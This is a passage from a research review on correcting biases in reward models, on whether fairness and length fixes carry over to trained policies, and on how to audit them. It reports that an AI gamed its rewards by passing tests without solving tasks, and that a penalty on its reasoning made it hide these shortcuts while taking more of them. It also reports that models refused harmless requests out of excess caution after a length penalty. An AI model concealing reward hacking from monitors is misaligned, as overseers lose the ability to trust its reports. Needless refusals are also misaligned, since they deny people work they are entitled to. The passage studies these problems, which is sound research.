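In Ouyang and colleagues' test, one version of the method raised accuracy on harmlessness pairs from 73.2% to 73.6% and lowered it on helpfulness pairs from 74.4% to 73.5%. Differences this small could be due to chance. In a brief check on social bias, more and less stereotyped sentences received more similar scores than before. This is promising, but it does not show whether the reward model predicts any group's preferences better or worse.

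### Whether a fair reward produces a fair policy

Choi and colleagues also state a theorem about policies trained on reward models. If two policies start from the same language model and are trained equally hard, one with a FARO reward and the other with an ordinary reward, the first should be at least as fair as the second, apart from a small error term.

Choi and colleagues start the proof from the ideal training formula, which they write with e^(r/β) in place of e^(βr). Their β measures how strongly training penalises departures from the original model, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. Under this formula, a larger score difference between two answers leads to a larger difference in their probabilities. They then assert that a smaller gap between groups in the reward must lead to a smaller one in the policy. This does not follow, because two groups can have the same average while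 their individual pairs are very different.

The earlier example with 60% averages shows how the step can fail. Suppose the policy writes each answer in a pair half the time before training. Suppose also that β is 0.2, so training multiplies score differences by 5. The next table compares a reward with equal averages to one that gives B's preferred answer 70% in every pair.

| Reward | Average probability of the preferred answer (A, B) | Gap | Share of preferred answers after training (A, B) | Gap |
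| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal averages | 60%, 60% | 0 points | 88%, 60% | 28 points |
| Unequal averages | 60%, 70% | 10 points | 88%, 99% | 10 points |

The reward with equal averages looks fairer but produces the less fair policy, because training turns the reward model's wrong rankings for group B into near-certain bad answers. This example shows that the theorem needs a further assumption about how scores vary within each group. Its figures are invented, so it doesn't show that FARO has this effect in practice.

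The theorem also concerns a reward that is fair on pairs like those in its training data, but the policy writes new texts. The BBQ results don't show whether the fairness carries over to those texts, because the reward model only picked from listed answers.

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, measured group bias in a reward model and then trained a policy against that model. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described someone as Black or white, or as female or male. They labelled whether the difference should affect the answer, and trained on pairs where it should not.

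The reward model scored identical answers higher when the prompt described a white or male person. This bonus was larger for answers that had been written in response to those prompts, so the model ranked answers somewhat differently depending on the person described. A policy could learn that difference in training, whereas an equal bonus for every answer to a prompt would have cancelled out.

Demir and colleagues first fine-tuned a small language model on 10,000 prompts that didn't mention people. It treated groups alike but wasn't very helpful. Ordinary training against the reward model made it more helpful but also widened the differences between groups. The wider differences appeared in yes-or-no decisions about people and in longer answers, which three language models judged for changes in advice, tone and assumptions about ability. This is direct evidence that optimisation can amplify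 a group bias, as the formula predicts.

They then tried four corrections. The simplest penalises the policy for predicting different next words after the two prompts. It did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests but much less well on longer answers, where the policy still inserted short remarks about the person's identity. An audit limited to multiple-choice questions would have overestimated the benefit.

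Another correction scores each answer under both prompts, swapping words such as "she" and "he" where necessary, and uses the average. This reduced stereotypes and differences in tone, but the policy added paragraphs of unrequested commentary about race or gender. Demir and colleagues suspect that this commentary scored well under both prompts. The policy trained without any correction scored even worse for unrequested commentary, so this may be a fault that the correction failed to remove rather than an error that it moved.

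The other two corrections penalise a gap in average reward. The basic penalty is

½ × (μ − μ′)²,

where μ and μ′ are the average rewards for answers to the two prompts. Each training step lowers the higher average and raises the lower one. If the averages are 3 and 2, the penalty disappears when both reach 2.5, but also when both are 2, so it allows levelling down. The most successful correction compares both sets of answers under the same prompt, which removes any offset that comes from the prompt alone.

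All the methods reached a similar reward on separate prompts that mentioned no group, so the corrections did not cause a large general loss of quality. Those prompts can't show whether answers for white or male users got worse. Every correction slowed the growth of bias, but none kept it at its starting level.

### Training against gender bias

Paraschou and colleagues ran the closest test of whether errors move from one attribute to another. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The implicit reward for an answer y is proportional to log(π(y) / π₀(y)), where π(y) is the probability the language model currently gives the answer and π₀(y) is the probability it gave before training.

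Paraschou and colleagues trained three models on 3,847 gender questions from BBQ. They turned each question into two preference pairs, each ranking the correct answer above one of the two wrong ones. Overall accuracy then rose on every attribute they tested, including race, religion and disability. The average gain was 14.5 percentage points for Mistral 7B, 7.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.7 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

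Separating ambiguous from unambiguous questions gives a different picture, especially for physical appearance.

| Model | Appearance, ambiguous | Appearance, unambiguous | Appearance, all questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% → 77.8% | 47.3% → 72.5% | 68.7% → 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% → 43.3% | 68.0% → 88.2% | 62.8% → 65.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1% → 85.7% | 66.9% → 75.6% | 77.5% → 80.7% |

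After training, the models more often named the right person when the text identified one, but less often chose "unknown" when it didn't. Llama correctly answered about 165 more of the 788 unambiguous questions and 113 fewer of the 788 ambiguous ones. The effect resembles lowering a classifier's threshold.

In Llama, accuracy on ambiguous questions rose by 19.8 points for gender and 11.6 for race, but fell by 5.6 for sexual orientation and 4.0 for disability. The models probably learned to recognise missing information in questions that resembled the gender questions, and became readier to name someone instead of choosing "unknown" in questions that did not. Training does not seem to have taught a general habit of naming someone, because that would have lowered accuracy for every attribute.

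The answer format may have contributed to Mistral's decline. Before training, Mistral often failed to reply with the single letter the test required. It gave usable answers to 757 of the 788 ambiguous appearance questions before training and 787 afterwards, and the reported accuracy appears to leave out the unusable ones. Counting all 788 questions, its correct answers fell from 672 to 612, a drop of 7.6 percentage points instead of 11.0. Llama and Qwen gave usable answers to all 788 before and after training, so the answer format can't explain their declines.

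The evidence for Qwen is the weakest of the three. Its drop was only 2.4 points, and the table of its ambiguous results contains an impossible p-value of 1.611. However, its figures for physical appearance agree with the overall accuracy reported elsewhere in the paper.

Paraschou and colleagues acknowledge that they trained and tested on the same kind of question, which makes it hard to tell whether the models learned about bias or learned the format. Training another copy of each model on similar questions with no social content would help. They also measured accuracy but not the direction of the mistakes. A wrong answer to an ambiguous question can name either the person the stereotype points to or the other person, so lower accuracy does not prove more stereotyping.

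Even so, the fall in Llama's accuracy is too large to dismiss, and it does not appear in the overall average. In the experiment, some errors rose on attributes that the training did not target, while other errors on the same attributes fell by more. This does not show that gains for women or men made results worse for people with a particular appearance.

### Racial bias triggered by dialect

Preference training can also change how a model responds to mentions of a group but not how it responds to the group's dialect. According to *Dialect vs Demographics*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that language models described African Americans fairly positively when the text named their race but judged them negatively when only the dialect suggested it. The contrast was greatest in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

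This contrast alone does not show that errors moved. If a measure of bias falls from 40 to 10 when the text names a race and stays at 40 when the text only uses the dialect, the difference grows from 0 to 30, but nobody is worse off. An audit that tested only named groups would still wrongly suggest that the bias had nearly gone.

Some later work suggests that alignment training may increase implicit bias. Paraschou and colleagues describe a comparison by Sun and colleagues (2025) of versions of Llama 3 70B with and without alignment training. When the context was ambiguous, the aligned version often did not represent race in its early internal processing. This probably kept its safeguards from activating and may have increased implicit bias. If so, training that made the model avoid race when answering directly also made it less able to detect when race was affecting its answers.

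Kondapally, Smerdon and C. (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested which stereotypical traits models associated with pairs of tweets that had the same meaning, one in standard English and one in African American English. Fine-tuning the models to treat the two versions alike reduced the average disparity for some traits when the models judged tweets one at a time, but the improvement did not hold consistently when they judged both versions together. A language model used to choose between two answers also compares texts side by side, so testing it on one text at a time could miss bias in its choices.

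They also found, unlike Hofmann, that labelling the dialect made the bias worse, and that this openly triggered bias remained pronounced even after safety training. Preference training therefore does not reliably remove even the bias that is easiest to test for.

A correction could also overshoot and harm the group that previously had the advantage. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) examined six models on three tasks and found 22 gender biases, all in favour of women, and 21 racial or ethnic biases, all in favour of the minority group. The paper presents overcorrection during preference training only as a hypothesis to explain these results. Testing it would require comparing otherwise identical versions of a model from before and after preference training.

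## Removing one feature bias from a reward model and then training against it

Most corrections to reward models target a feature of the text, such as length, rather than a group of people. Researchers have often trained policies against the corrected scores and in a few cases also measured what else changed.

Training pushes a policy towards whatever the reward model over-rewards. If a developer stops the reward model from over-rewarding long answers, it may still over-reward confident or flattering ones, and training can push the policy further towards those. Lamparth and colleagues prove that an audit can miss this effect, called reward bias substitution, and report an experiment in which it seems to have happened.

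### Subtracting the score's dependence on length

The fix they analyse starts with a linear regression. The developer scores a fixed set of answers, the audit distribution, and fits the scores to a list of features such as length, stated confidence and agreement with the user. The coefficient for length, g, is the number of points the score adds for each extra unit of length when the other features stay the same. The fix subtracts that contribution:

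new score = old score − g × length.

Suppose g is 2 points per 100 words, and the score also adds 1 point for each step on a confidence scale. The fix subtracts 6 points from a 300-word answer and 2 points from a 100-word one. If the developer repeats the regression on the same answers, the length coefficient is exactly zero and the confidence coefficient is still 1, because subtracting g × length lowers the length coefficient by g and doesn't change the others. An audit that repeats this regression will therefore always pass, whatever happens in training.

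A corrected score that is neutral about length in an audit can still be biased on the answers a policy writes. Suppose the original score adds 2 points per 100 words up to 300 words and nothing after that, and every answer in the audit has fewer than 300 words. The correction subtracts 2 points per 100 words at every length, including beyond 300 words, where the original score added no bonus. A 600-word answer therefore scores 4 points lower than an equally good 400-word one, and a policy that writes long answers would face a bias towards shorter ones. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Zhao and colleagues that found a curve of this shape, with scores levelling off beyond about 100 tokens (words or parts of words).

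### Five possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a fix by comparing a policy trained on the original score with one trained on the corrected score. They check whether the answers improved and whether any untargeted feature irrelevant to quality changed.

- Success: the answers get better and no other irrelevant feature changes.
- Success with side effects: the answers get better, but another irrelevant feature changes too.
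- Substitution: another irrelevant feature changes and the answers get no better, or get worse.
- Overcorrection: the answers get worse and no other irrelevant feature changes.
- No effect: neither quality nor the other features change.

Overcorrection can happen because the developer subtracted too much, in which case a smaller correction would help. It can also happen because the feature carried real information about quality, as length does when a question needs a detailed answer. In that case, even a small correction can do harm.

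The definitions count a change in either direction as a side effect, even a welcome one, such as a policy becoming less flattering after a length fix. The outcome can also depend on the audit distribution. A developer who estimates g from human preferences may get a different correction, and a different policy, than one who uses a language model's preferences.

### Why an audit cannot tell these outcomes apart

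The main theorem is that no statistic calculated on the audit distribution can always distinguish success, success with side effects, substitution and overcorrection from one another. The theorem applies to ranking accuracy, win rates and every other measure based on a fixed set of scored answers. It holds even if the auditor knows the true quality of each answer in the set.

The proof describes four starting policies with identical audit results but different outcomes. A simplified version uses three features, each measured in standard deviations, that are uncorrelated in the audit. The original score is length + confidence + accuracy, and true quality is accuracy alone. The fix removes length, leaving confidence + accuracy.

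Suppose the features of the starting policy's answers are normally distributed, and training multiplies the probability of each answer by e to the power of its score. Training then raises each feature's average by the sum of its correlations with the features in the score, counting its correlation with itself as 1. Removing length from the score removes one term from that sum, so each feature's average ends up lower by its correlation with length, or higher if that correlation is negative.

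| Correlation of confidence with length | Correlation of accuracy with length | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Success with side effects |
| −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

Length falls by one standard deviation in every row. The audit results are also the same in every row, because the correlations are measured in the policy's answers and the audit uses other answers. In the substitution row, the policy's longer answers are more accurate and less confident, perhaps because they include more hedging. Rewarding length had been holding confidence down, so confidence rises when that reward is removed.

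The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. Audits on fixed answers still have some predictive value. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and then optimised policies against them. The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with policy performance under best-of-N and 0.61 under reinforcement learning.

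A second theorem shows that the outcome is always identifiable if the auditor measures true quality and every irrelevant feature in the answers of both the policy trained with the fix and the one trained without it. This nearly restates the definitions, since those measurements define the outcomes. The condition is hard to meet because nobody has a complete list of irrelevant features or a perfect measure of quality. Lamparth and colleagues accept that a real test can rule out substitution only among the features it measures.

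### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against the public reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and ran each setting four times.

| Measure | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
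| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open factual questions) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty would have looked successful if only length and MMLU had been checked. But TriviaQA accuracy fell to 41% with the penalty and stayed at the original model's 56% without it, so the penalty caused the fall. The size of the fall is uncertain because the 95% interval for the 41% figure runs from 29% to 52%, but that interval does not overlap with the one for training without the penalty (53% to 58%). Sycophancy, measured by how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it, did not change significantly.

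Lamparth and colleagues describe the result as pressure moving from length to confidence. This fits their definition of substitution, since an untargeted feature rose and quality fell. However, most of the increase in overconfidence came from additional wrong answers. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, and 15 of those points came from lower accuracy.

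The experiment also doesn't show that a preference for confidence caused the wrong answers. Earlier work found that reward models tend to score confident answers higher, but Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether confidence affected the score more in the new policy's answers. The length penalty may simply have been too large. They chose its size in advance instead of estimating it from how much the score depended on length, and training without a penalty had lengthened answers only from 192 to 204 tokens. With a penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens, a 170-token answer loses 2.7 fewer points than a 204-token one. By the Bradley–Terry rule, that difference turns an even choice into a 94% preference for the shorter answer.

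### Reward models that already penalise long answers

The reward model in that experiment may have been undervaluing some long answers before anyone added a penalty. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested it and four other reward models on grade-school maths. For each question, they compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with two versions of a correct answer, one concise (about 171 words) and one padded (about 477 words). An ideal reward model would prefer the concise and padded versions to the wrong answer equally often.

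The oldest of the five reward models did better when the correct answer was long, the familiar length bias. Several newer ones showed the opposite bias, ranking a wrong answer above the correct one more often when the correct one was long. Their developers had trained them on data curated to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

The direction of the bias can depend on the text. On RewardBench 2, which covers a wider range of tasks, the Skywork model's scores still rose with length (correlation 0.27), though some of the longer answers may have deserved their higher scores. A single correction for length could therefore help on one kind of question and hurt on another.

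Fein and colleagues propose a fix that changes the reward model's internal representation of the answer. They average the difference between its representations of long and concise correct answers to the same question, which gives a direction p associated with length. The fix removes the part of each representation h that lies along that direction before the model calculates a score:

new h = h − (p · h) × p.

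This narrowed the accuracy gap between long and concise answers in both the old and newer models. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues tested only whether the loss was smaller than five points, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models on that leaderboard. The measured drop of 0.8 points is better evidence that the loss is small than passing that test.

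The same method can help one reward model and harm another. Fein and colleagues attached a statement of low, medium or high confidence to answers and measured the correlation between a reward model favouring high confidence and ranking the answer correctly. Removing the directions for stated confidence raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in the Skywork model from the length-penalty experiment. Removing only half of the component along those directions left the second model's correlation unchanged, so the drop came from correcting too much.

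To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a user's suggestion to the prompt. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models favoured it 24 to 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other losses. Like a change of threshold, the fix exchanged one kind of error for another. The reward models seem to represent agreement in much the same way whether the user is right or wrong.

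### Passing across prompts and failing within them

Some fixes for length bias pass an audit because the audit compares the wrong pairs of answers. In an invented example, two prompts each have two equally good answers.

| Prompt | Length in words | Corrected score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 2 |
| 1 | 200 | 0 |
| 2 | 300 | 3 |
| 2 | 400 | 1 |

Across all four answers, the correlation between length and score is zero. But the longer answer to each prompt scores two points lower than the shorter one, so best-of-N always picks the shorter one. The higher scores on the second prompt offset this difference in the overall correlation, but they don't affect best-of-N, which only compares answers to the same prompt.

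Lamparth and colleagues found a similar pattern when they retested a correction by Huang and colleagues. The correction fits a curve of score against length across all answers and subtracts it from the scores. Lamparth and colleagues had five reward models each choose the best of 64 answers per prompt. On general instructions, the correction cut the average size of the correlation between score and length across prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. Within prompts, the average size rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and the correlation mostly became negative, meaning that longer answers scored lower.

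The correction had a mixed effect on quality. After an adjustment for length, the answers chosen with it won significantly less than half of comparisons for two reward models and more than half for two others, though always within two points of half. On maths questions, the share of one reward model's choices that were correct fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Fein and colleagues' method did better, improving the win rate for four of the five reward models, but for the fifth it won only 46.2% of comparisons.

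This comparison is not independent, because Lamparth, Fein and Kochenderfer co-wrote both papers and were testing their own method against a rival's. They used one untuned setting for the rival method, although Huang and colleagues had applied it the same way. Both papers report results from this test, so those results count as one piece of evidence.

### Results from other groups

Lamparth and colleagues also summarise work by Miao and colleagues that points to the same problem. Miao and colleagues trained three models with a fixed length penalty. Answer quality still declined late in training, and the models began to habitually refuse requests out of excessive caution. They showed this with examples but did not compare refusal rates with and without the penalty.

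Wang, Donoway and Murfet retrained a reward model after giving less weight to training pairs that encouraged surface biases. Its accuracy on one set of safety prompts fell by 44 points. They traced this to the reduced weight on pairs in which a long, helpful answer was preferred to a short refusal. The reward model had shifted towards rewarding refusals of harmless requests, but they did not train a policy against it.

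Park and colleagues provide direct evidence that a bias can look smaller in an audit than in a policy's own answers. They found that in ordinary DPO, the implicit reward was only weakly related to length on data like the training pairs, but strongly related to length on the trained policy's answers. Adding a length penalty made the answers shorter, but in 11 of 12 settings length still explained 19 to 37% of the variation in the reward for the policy's answers.

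These results make it unlikely that the problem is peculiar to one team's experiments. None of them measured enough to separate substitution from overcorrection.

### Fixes reported as clean

Other studies report large benefits with little or no downside. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) rescales rewards during training to discourage needless length. With Qwen3-8B, ordinary training doubled the average answer length from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, while the new method kept it at 1,178. The model's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, an automated test of chat quality, still rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

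That is strong evidence that controlling length doesn't have to make answers worse overall. It cannot rule out substitution, because a confident tone may raise scores from the automated judge as much as from a reward model. In the length-penalty experiment, MMLU scores also did not drop, even though accuracy on open questions fell by 15 points.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a weaker link between length and reward, and accuracy 2.0 to 2.7 points higher, on a benchmark where surface features favour the worse answer. These results are on an audit distribution, so the first theorem applies to them.

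Causal methods try to teach a reward model which features affect quality, often by adding pairs in which only an irrelevant feature changes. Lamparth and colleagues describe one such method, CROME, by Srivastava and colleagues, which raised the policy's win rate from 52.4% to 59.9%. It is also one of the few methods for which a possible side effect has been measured. With best-of-N, refusals of harmless prompts were 0.1 to 0.7 points more common than with the uncorrected reward model, a small increase if it is real.

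A developer could also keep the policy closer to the original model. According to *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), this can greatly reduce how much the policy exploits the reward, but it limits what the policy can learn and can lower its final quality.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published fixes and found that none had enough evidence to establish success. For five, answers got worse in at least one setting, including two where the evidence comes from the survey's own retest. Twelve others improved the policy's answers, but their studies did not track enough untargeted features to rule out substitution. Studies of the remaining 13 did not isolate or measure the fix's effect on the policy's quality. No study in the survey measured the policy's stated confidence.

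A fix can fall short of the survey's high standard and still work. Twelve reports of better answers are some reason to think many fixes help overall, even if some also have side effects. The survey does not estimate how often substitution occurs.

### A penalty on visible shortcuts

A correction can also make bad behaviour harder to see without reducing it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning the reward without doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that passes its tests but doesn't solve the problem.

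According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones increased from about 11 to 46.

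In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports the explanation that the penalty trained the model to stop mentioning them. The run was small, was not part of any production model, and did not involve a feature bias in a reward model or a group of people. But an auditor who searched the reasoning for mentions of shortcuts would have seen an improvement while the behaviour got worse.

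### Whether the theorem conflicts with FARO's guarantee

Under the first theorem, no test on fixed answers can establish that a fix succeeded. This seems to contradict Choi and colleagues' guarantee that FARO's fairer reward will produce a policy at least as fair as the one an ordinary reward would produce.

FARO's guarantee and the theorem don't conflict, because the guarantee covers only the gap that FARO targets, while success in the theorem also depends on quality and on other features. In the table of four starting policies, length falls by the same amount in every row, so a guarantee that the fix will reduce length would be true in all four, including the two where accuracy gets worse. Similarly, a FARO policy could have a smaller gap between two groups and still give both worse answers, or become more biased on an attribute that FARO did not target.

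The guarantee is doubtful even for the gap it targets, because its proof is missing an assumption and because it covers only pairs like those in FARO's training data.

### From features to groups

Removing a feature bias can increase errors for a group if the feature is related to what that group needs. Suppose a reward model scores the better of two answers one point higher for both group A and group B. For A, the two answers are equally long. Members of B more often ask for step-by-step explanations, so for them the better answer is 100 tokens longer. The policy initially gives each answer half the time, and training multiplies the odds of the better answer by e to the power of the score difference.

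| Penalty per 100 tokens | Better answer given to A | Better answer given to B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73% | 73% |
| 0.8 points | 73% | 55% |
| 1.5 points | 73% | 38% |

The penalty is the same for every token, regardless of group, but all the additional errors affect group B. An audit that checked only average length and quality would find shorter answers and a modest loss of quality.

The loss might not appear in the average. If a fix made answers 10 points worse for B and 10 points better for an equally large group A, average quality would not change. Under Lamparth and colleagues' scheme, this would count as no effect, provided that no other irrelevant feature changed on average. The scheme can track dialect in an answer as another feature, but detecting unequal quality requires separate results for each group of users.

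Removing a feature bias could also help a group. A reward model that overvalues formal language probably undervalues African American Language, so removing the bonus for formality might narrow the gap between dialects. But if the reward model still overvalued standard grammar, training could push the policy further towards it and cancel the gain. It is hard to predict even whether a length penalty would help or hurt the dialect. In Mire and colleagues' example, "What my partner iPhone PIN?" has one word fewer than the mainstream version, so a penalty on words would slightly favour the dialect. A penalty on tokens might not, because the model may split unfamiliar spellings into more tokens.

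All of this is inference. The survey of 30 fixes lists length and refusals as the only untargeted behaviours that researchers tracked in the policy's answers. It lists no tracking of errors by group or dialect. The closest surveyed method is by Feng and colleagues, and it targets stereotypes along with surface shortcuts. They report better accuracy on tests of social bias, but that doesn't show whether the answers got worse for a particular group of users.

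Some indirect support comes from classifiers. Adragna and colleagues found that a toxicity classifier trained to ignore identity came to rely on comment length, so a model can switch from a cue about a group to a surface feature. Nobody has shown the reverse in a reward model, where correcting a length bias would make the score depend more on dialect.

Removing a single internal direction is unlikely to work as well for dialect bias as it does for length bias. Fein and colleagues expect fairness to be among the biases that resist this method, but they did not test this. Yang's finding that reward models favour isolated African American English words but penalise the dialect in longer passages also supports this expectation.

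## How to audit a reward model before and after a fix

To audit a bias fix, an auditor compares the fixed reward model with a copy that the developer retrained in the same way but without the fix. The auditor tests both on the same pairs of answers, then trains policies against each model and tests those too. The pair test takes little compute and shows which groups' rankings changed. It can't replace the policy test because, as Lamparth and colleagues proved, an auditor can't always tell from results on a fixed set of answers whether a fix succeeded or moved the bias.

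### How well benchmark scores predict trained behaviour

Developers mostly judge reward models by their ranking accuracy on a benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of which come with one right answer and three wrong ones. The prompts test factual accuracy, following precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and handling questions with several right answers. None of these categories compares groups of people, so a fix could increase errors for speakers of a dialect without changing the score.

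The benchmark predicts best-of-N results well. Across 113 reward models, its score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of answers chosen from 16 candidates. It predicts reinforcement learning results much less well. In tests with 17 reward models, all reasonably matched reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, even if the reward model ranked near the top.

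In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four policies against 13 reward models. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They measured improvement with another reward model, but found similar trends when a GPT model judged the answers. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) had already reported that a higher benchmark score for a reward model did not necessarily mean the model trained with it would be better.

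Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart a reward model's scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that a policy learns slowly when its answers all get similar scores. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward model with strong accuracy on fixed answers gave nearly the same score to all four of a policy's answers to a question. A smaller reward model, whose scores varied more, trained the best policy in the comparison. A reward model could also rank answers to dialect prompts correctly but by tiny margins. The policy would then learn less from those prompts, so an auditor should report the spread of scores for each group as well as the accuracy.

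Accuracy also doesn't measure whether a model's reasons for a choice are sound. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that write an explanation before choosing an answer. The first model scored 87.9 on RewardBench 2 and the second scored 88.5, but a policy trained against the first kept improving while one trained against the second collapsed. The first model gave unsound reasons for 20.1% of its correct choices, and the second for 36.7%. With only two models, the comparison doesn't prove that unsound reasons caused the collapse.

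All these studies measured overall quality, so they don't show how well a reward model's accuracy for a group on fixed pairs predicts the answers that group will get after training. But they give little reason to assume it predicts them well.

### Choosing the groups and the criterion in advance

Before scoring anything, the auditor should write down which groups, intersections of groups and text features to test, and what would count as harm. If a fix has no effect on any of 20 groups, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant change at the 5% level, assuming independent tests. An auditor who chose the groups after seeing the results could make almost any fix look harmful or helpful.

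*Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) is an audit of models that predict how students will answer questions. In one dataset, every type of model seemed biased by age until the researchers corrected for the number of statistical tests. Bias on the worst single skill was five times the overall figure. An audit of a reward model should therefore check topics such as health or law as well as groups, because a small average change for a dialect can hide a large one on a single topic.

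The criterion has to be precise enough to calculate. For example, it could require that neither of two error rates rise by more than one percentage point in any listed group. The first is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to a needless refusal, and the second is the share in which it gives the higher score to a dangerous reply. Measuring them separately matters because a fix can lower one and raise the other while leaving accuracy unchanged.

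### Building matched pairs

Each test item needs a prompt with a better and a worse answer, in two versions that differ only in dialect or in the identity they mention. Mire and colleagues show how to do this for dialect. They removed programming questions from RewardBench, because translating the keywords would have broken the code, and rewrote the rest in African American Language, partly with ten grammar rules. Three speakers of the dialect had earlier checked those rules on more than 2,500 sentence pairs, and a majority judged each rule correct at least 91.4% of the time.

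Mire and colleagues kept the original labels for the rewritten answers, but a change of wording can change which answer is better. An audit should therefore have members of the group label the rewritten pairs, and should put pairs on which their judgement differs from the original label in a separate set.

Identity tests also need a neutral comparison. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) wrote one answer to each of 127 questions and had three reward models score it with and without a description of the user. Describing the user as distressed raised one model's scores by 0.76 standard deviations and lowered the other two models' scores by 1.08 and 1.12. But describing the user as driven and assertive lowered those two models' scores about as much, so they may have been reacting to the extra text. Scoring the answers with a neutral description, such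 as the user's hobbies, would test this.

An auditor needs to score at least two answers per prompt to see whether the description of the user changes their order or the gap between their scores. One answer isn't enough, because an equal deduction from every answer to a prompt cancels out in training. Harry and colleagues used only one answer per question, so their test can't support their conclusion that the choice of reward model decides whether a policy learns to favour or neglect vulnerable users. More than two answers is better, since Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found that adding answers per prompt made accuracy a better predictor of policy results, even with the same labelling budget.

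Planting a known bias is a good way to check the audit's design. For example, if the auditor subtracts one point from the score of every answer written in dialect, the test should detect the change. It can do so only if some pairs contain one answer in each dialect.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) used planted biases in an audit of five language models that ranked applicants for jobs, loans and medical care. They measured a planted difference of 0.50 as 0.48, and one of 0.10 as 0.08. The interval for the smaller difference included zero, so the audit could not reliably detect biases that small.

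One study found that the format of a test can affect the result as much as bias does. Applicants listed first gained 0.11 places on average, which is at least comparable to the largest demographic effect. The models ranked applications equal every time when only the name differed, but also when only a hobby differed. When asked the purpose of these requests, the models described 89% of the hobby comparisons as tests of bias or fairness, so equal rankings in such an obvious test are weak evidence of fairness.

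These were language models giving verdicts. List order can't bias a reward model that scores one answer at a time, but it can bias one that compares answers side by side, so the auditor should present each pair in both orders. Mixing the matched versions into a larger set instead of showing them together would also help.

Matched pairs made by rewriting standard English prompts in a dialect, however carefully, test how the model handles the dialect but not the questions its speakers actually ask. Song and colleagues point out that different groups may ask different questions, and that users rarely state their demographic group. The audit therefore also needs prompts collected from members of each group, even though those prompts have no exact counterpart in another group.

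### Counting changes in both directions

The auditor scores the same pairs with both reward models. Here is an invented result for 1,000 pairs from one group.

| | Right with the fix | Wrong with the fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right without the fix | 760 | 40 |
| Wrong without the fix | 20 | 180 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, a net loss of 20 pairs. Of the 60 pairs whose result changed, 40 went from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. McNemar's test, which Mire and colleagues used to compare dialects, checks whether chance could explain that split and leaves out the 940 pairs whose result stayed the same. The statistic is (40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 6.7, which gives a p-value of about 0.01. The 95% interval for the loss runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 points.

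Whether a net loss is statistically significant depends on how many pairs changed in each direction. If 100 pairs had gone from right to wrong and 80 from wrong to right, the net loss would still be 2 points, but the statistic would be only 2.2 and the p-value about 0.14. Mire and colleagues found that four reward models lost about two points of accuracy on African American Language, but the loss was significant for only one of them.

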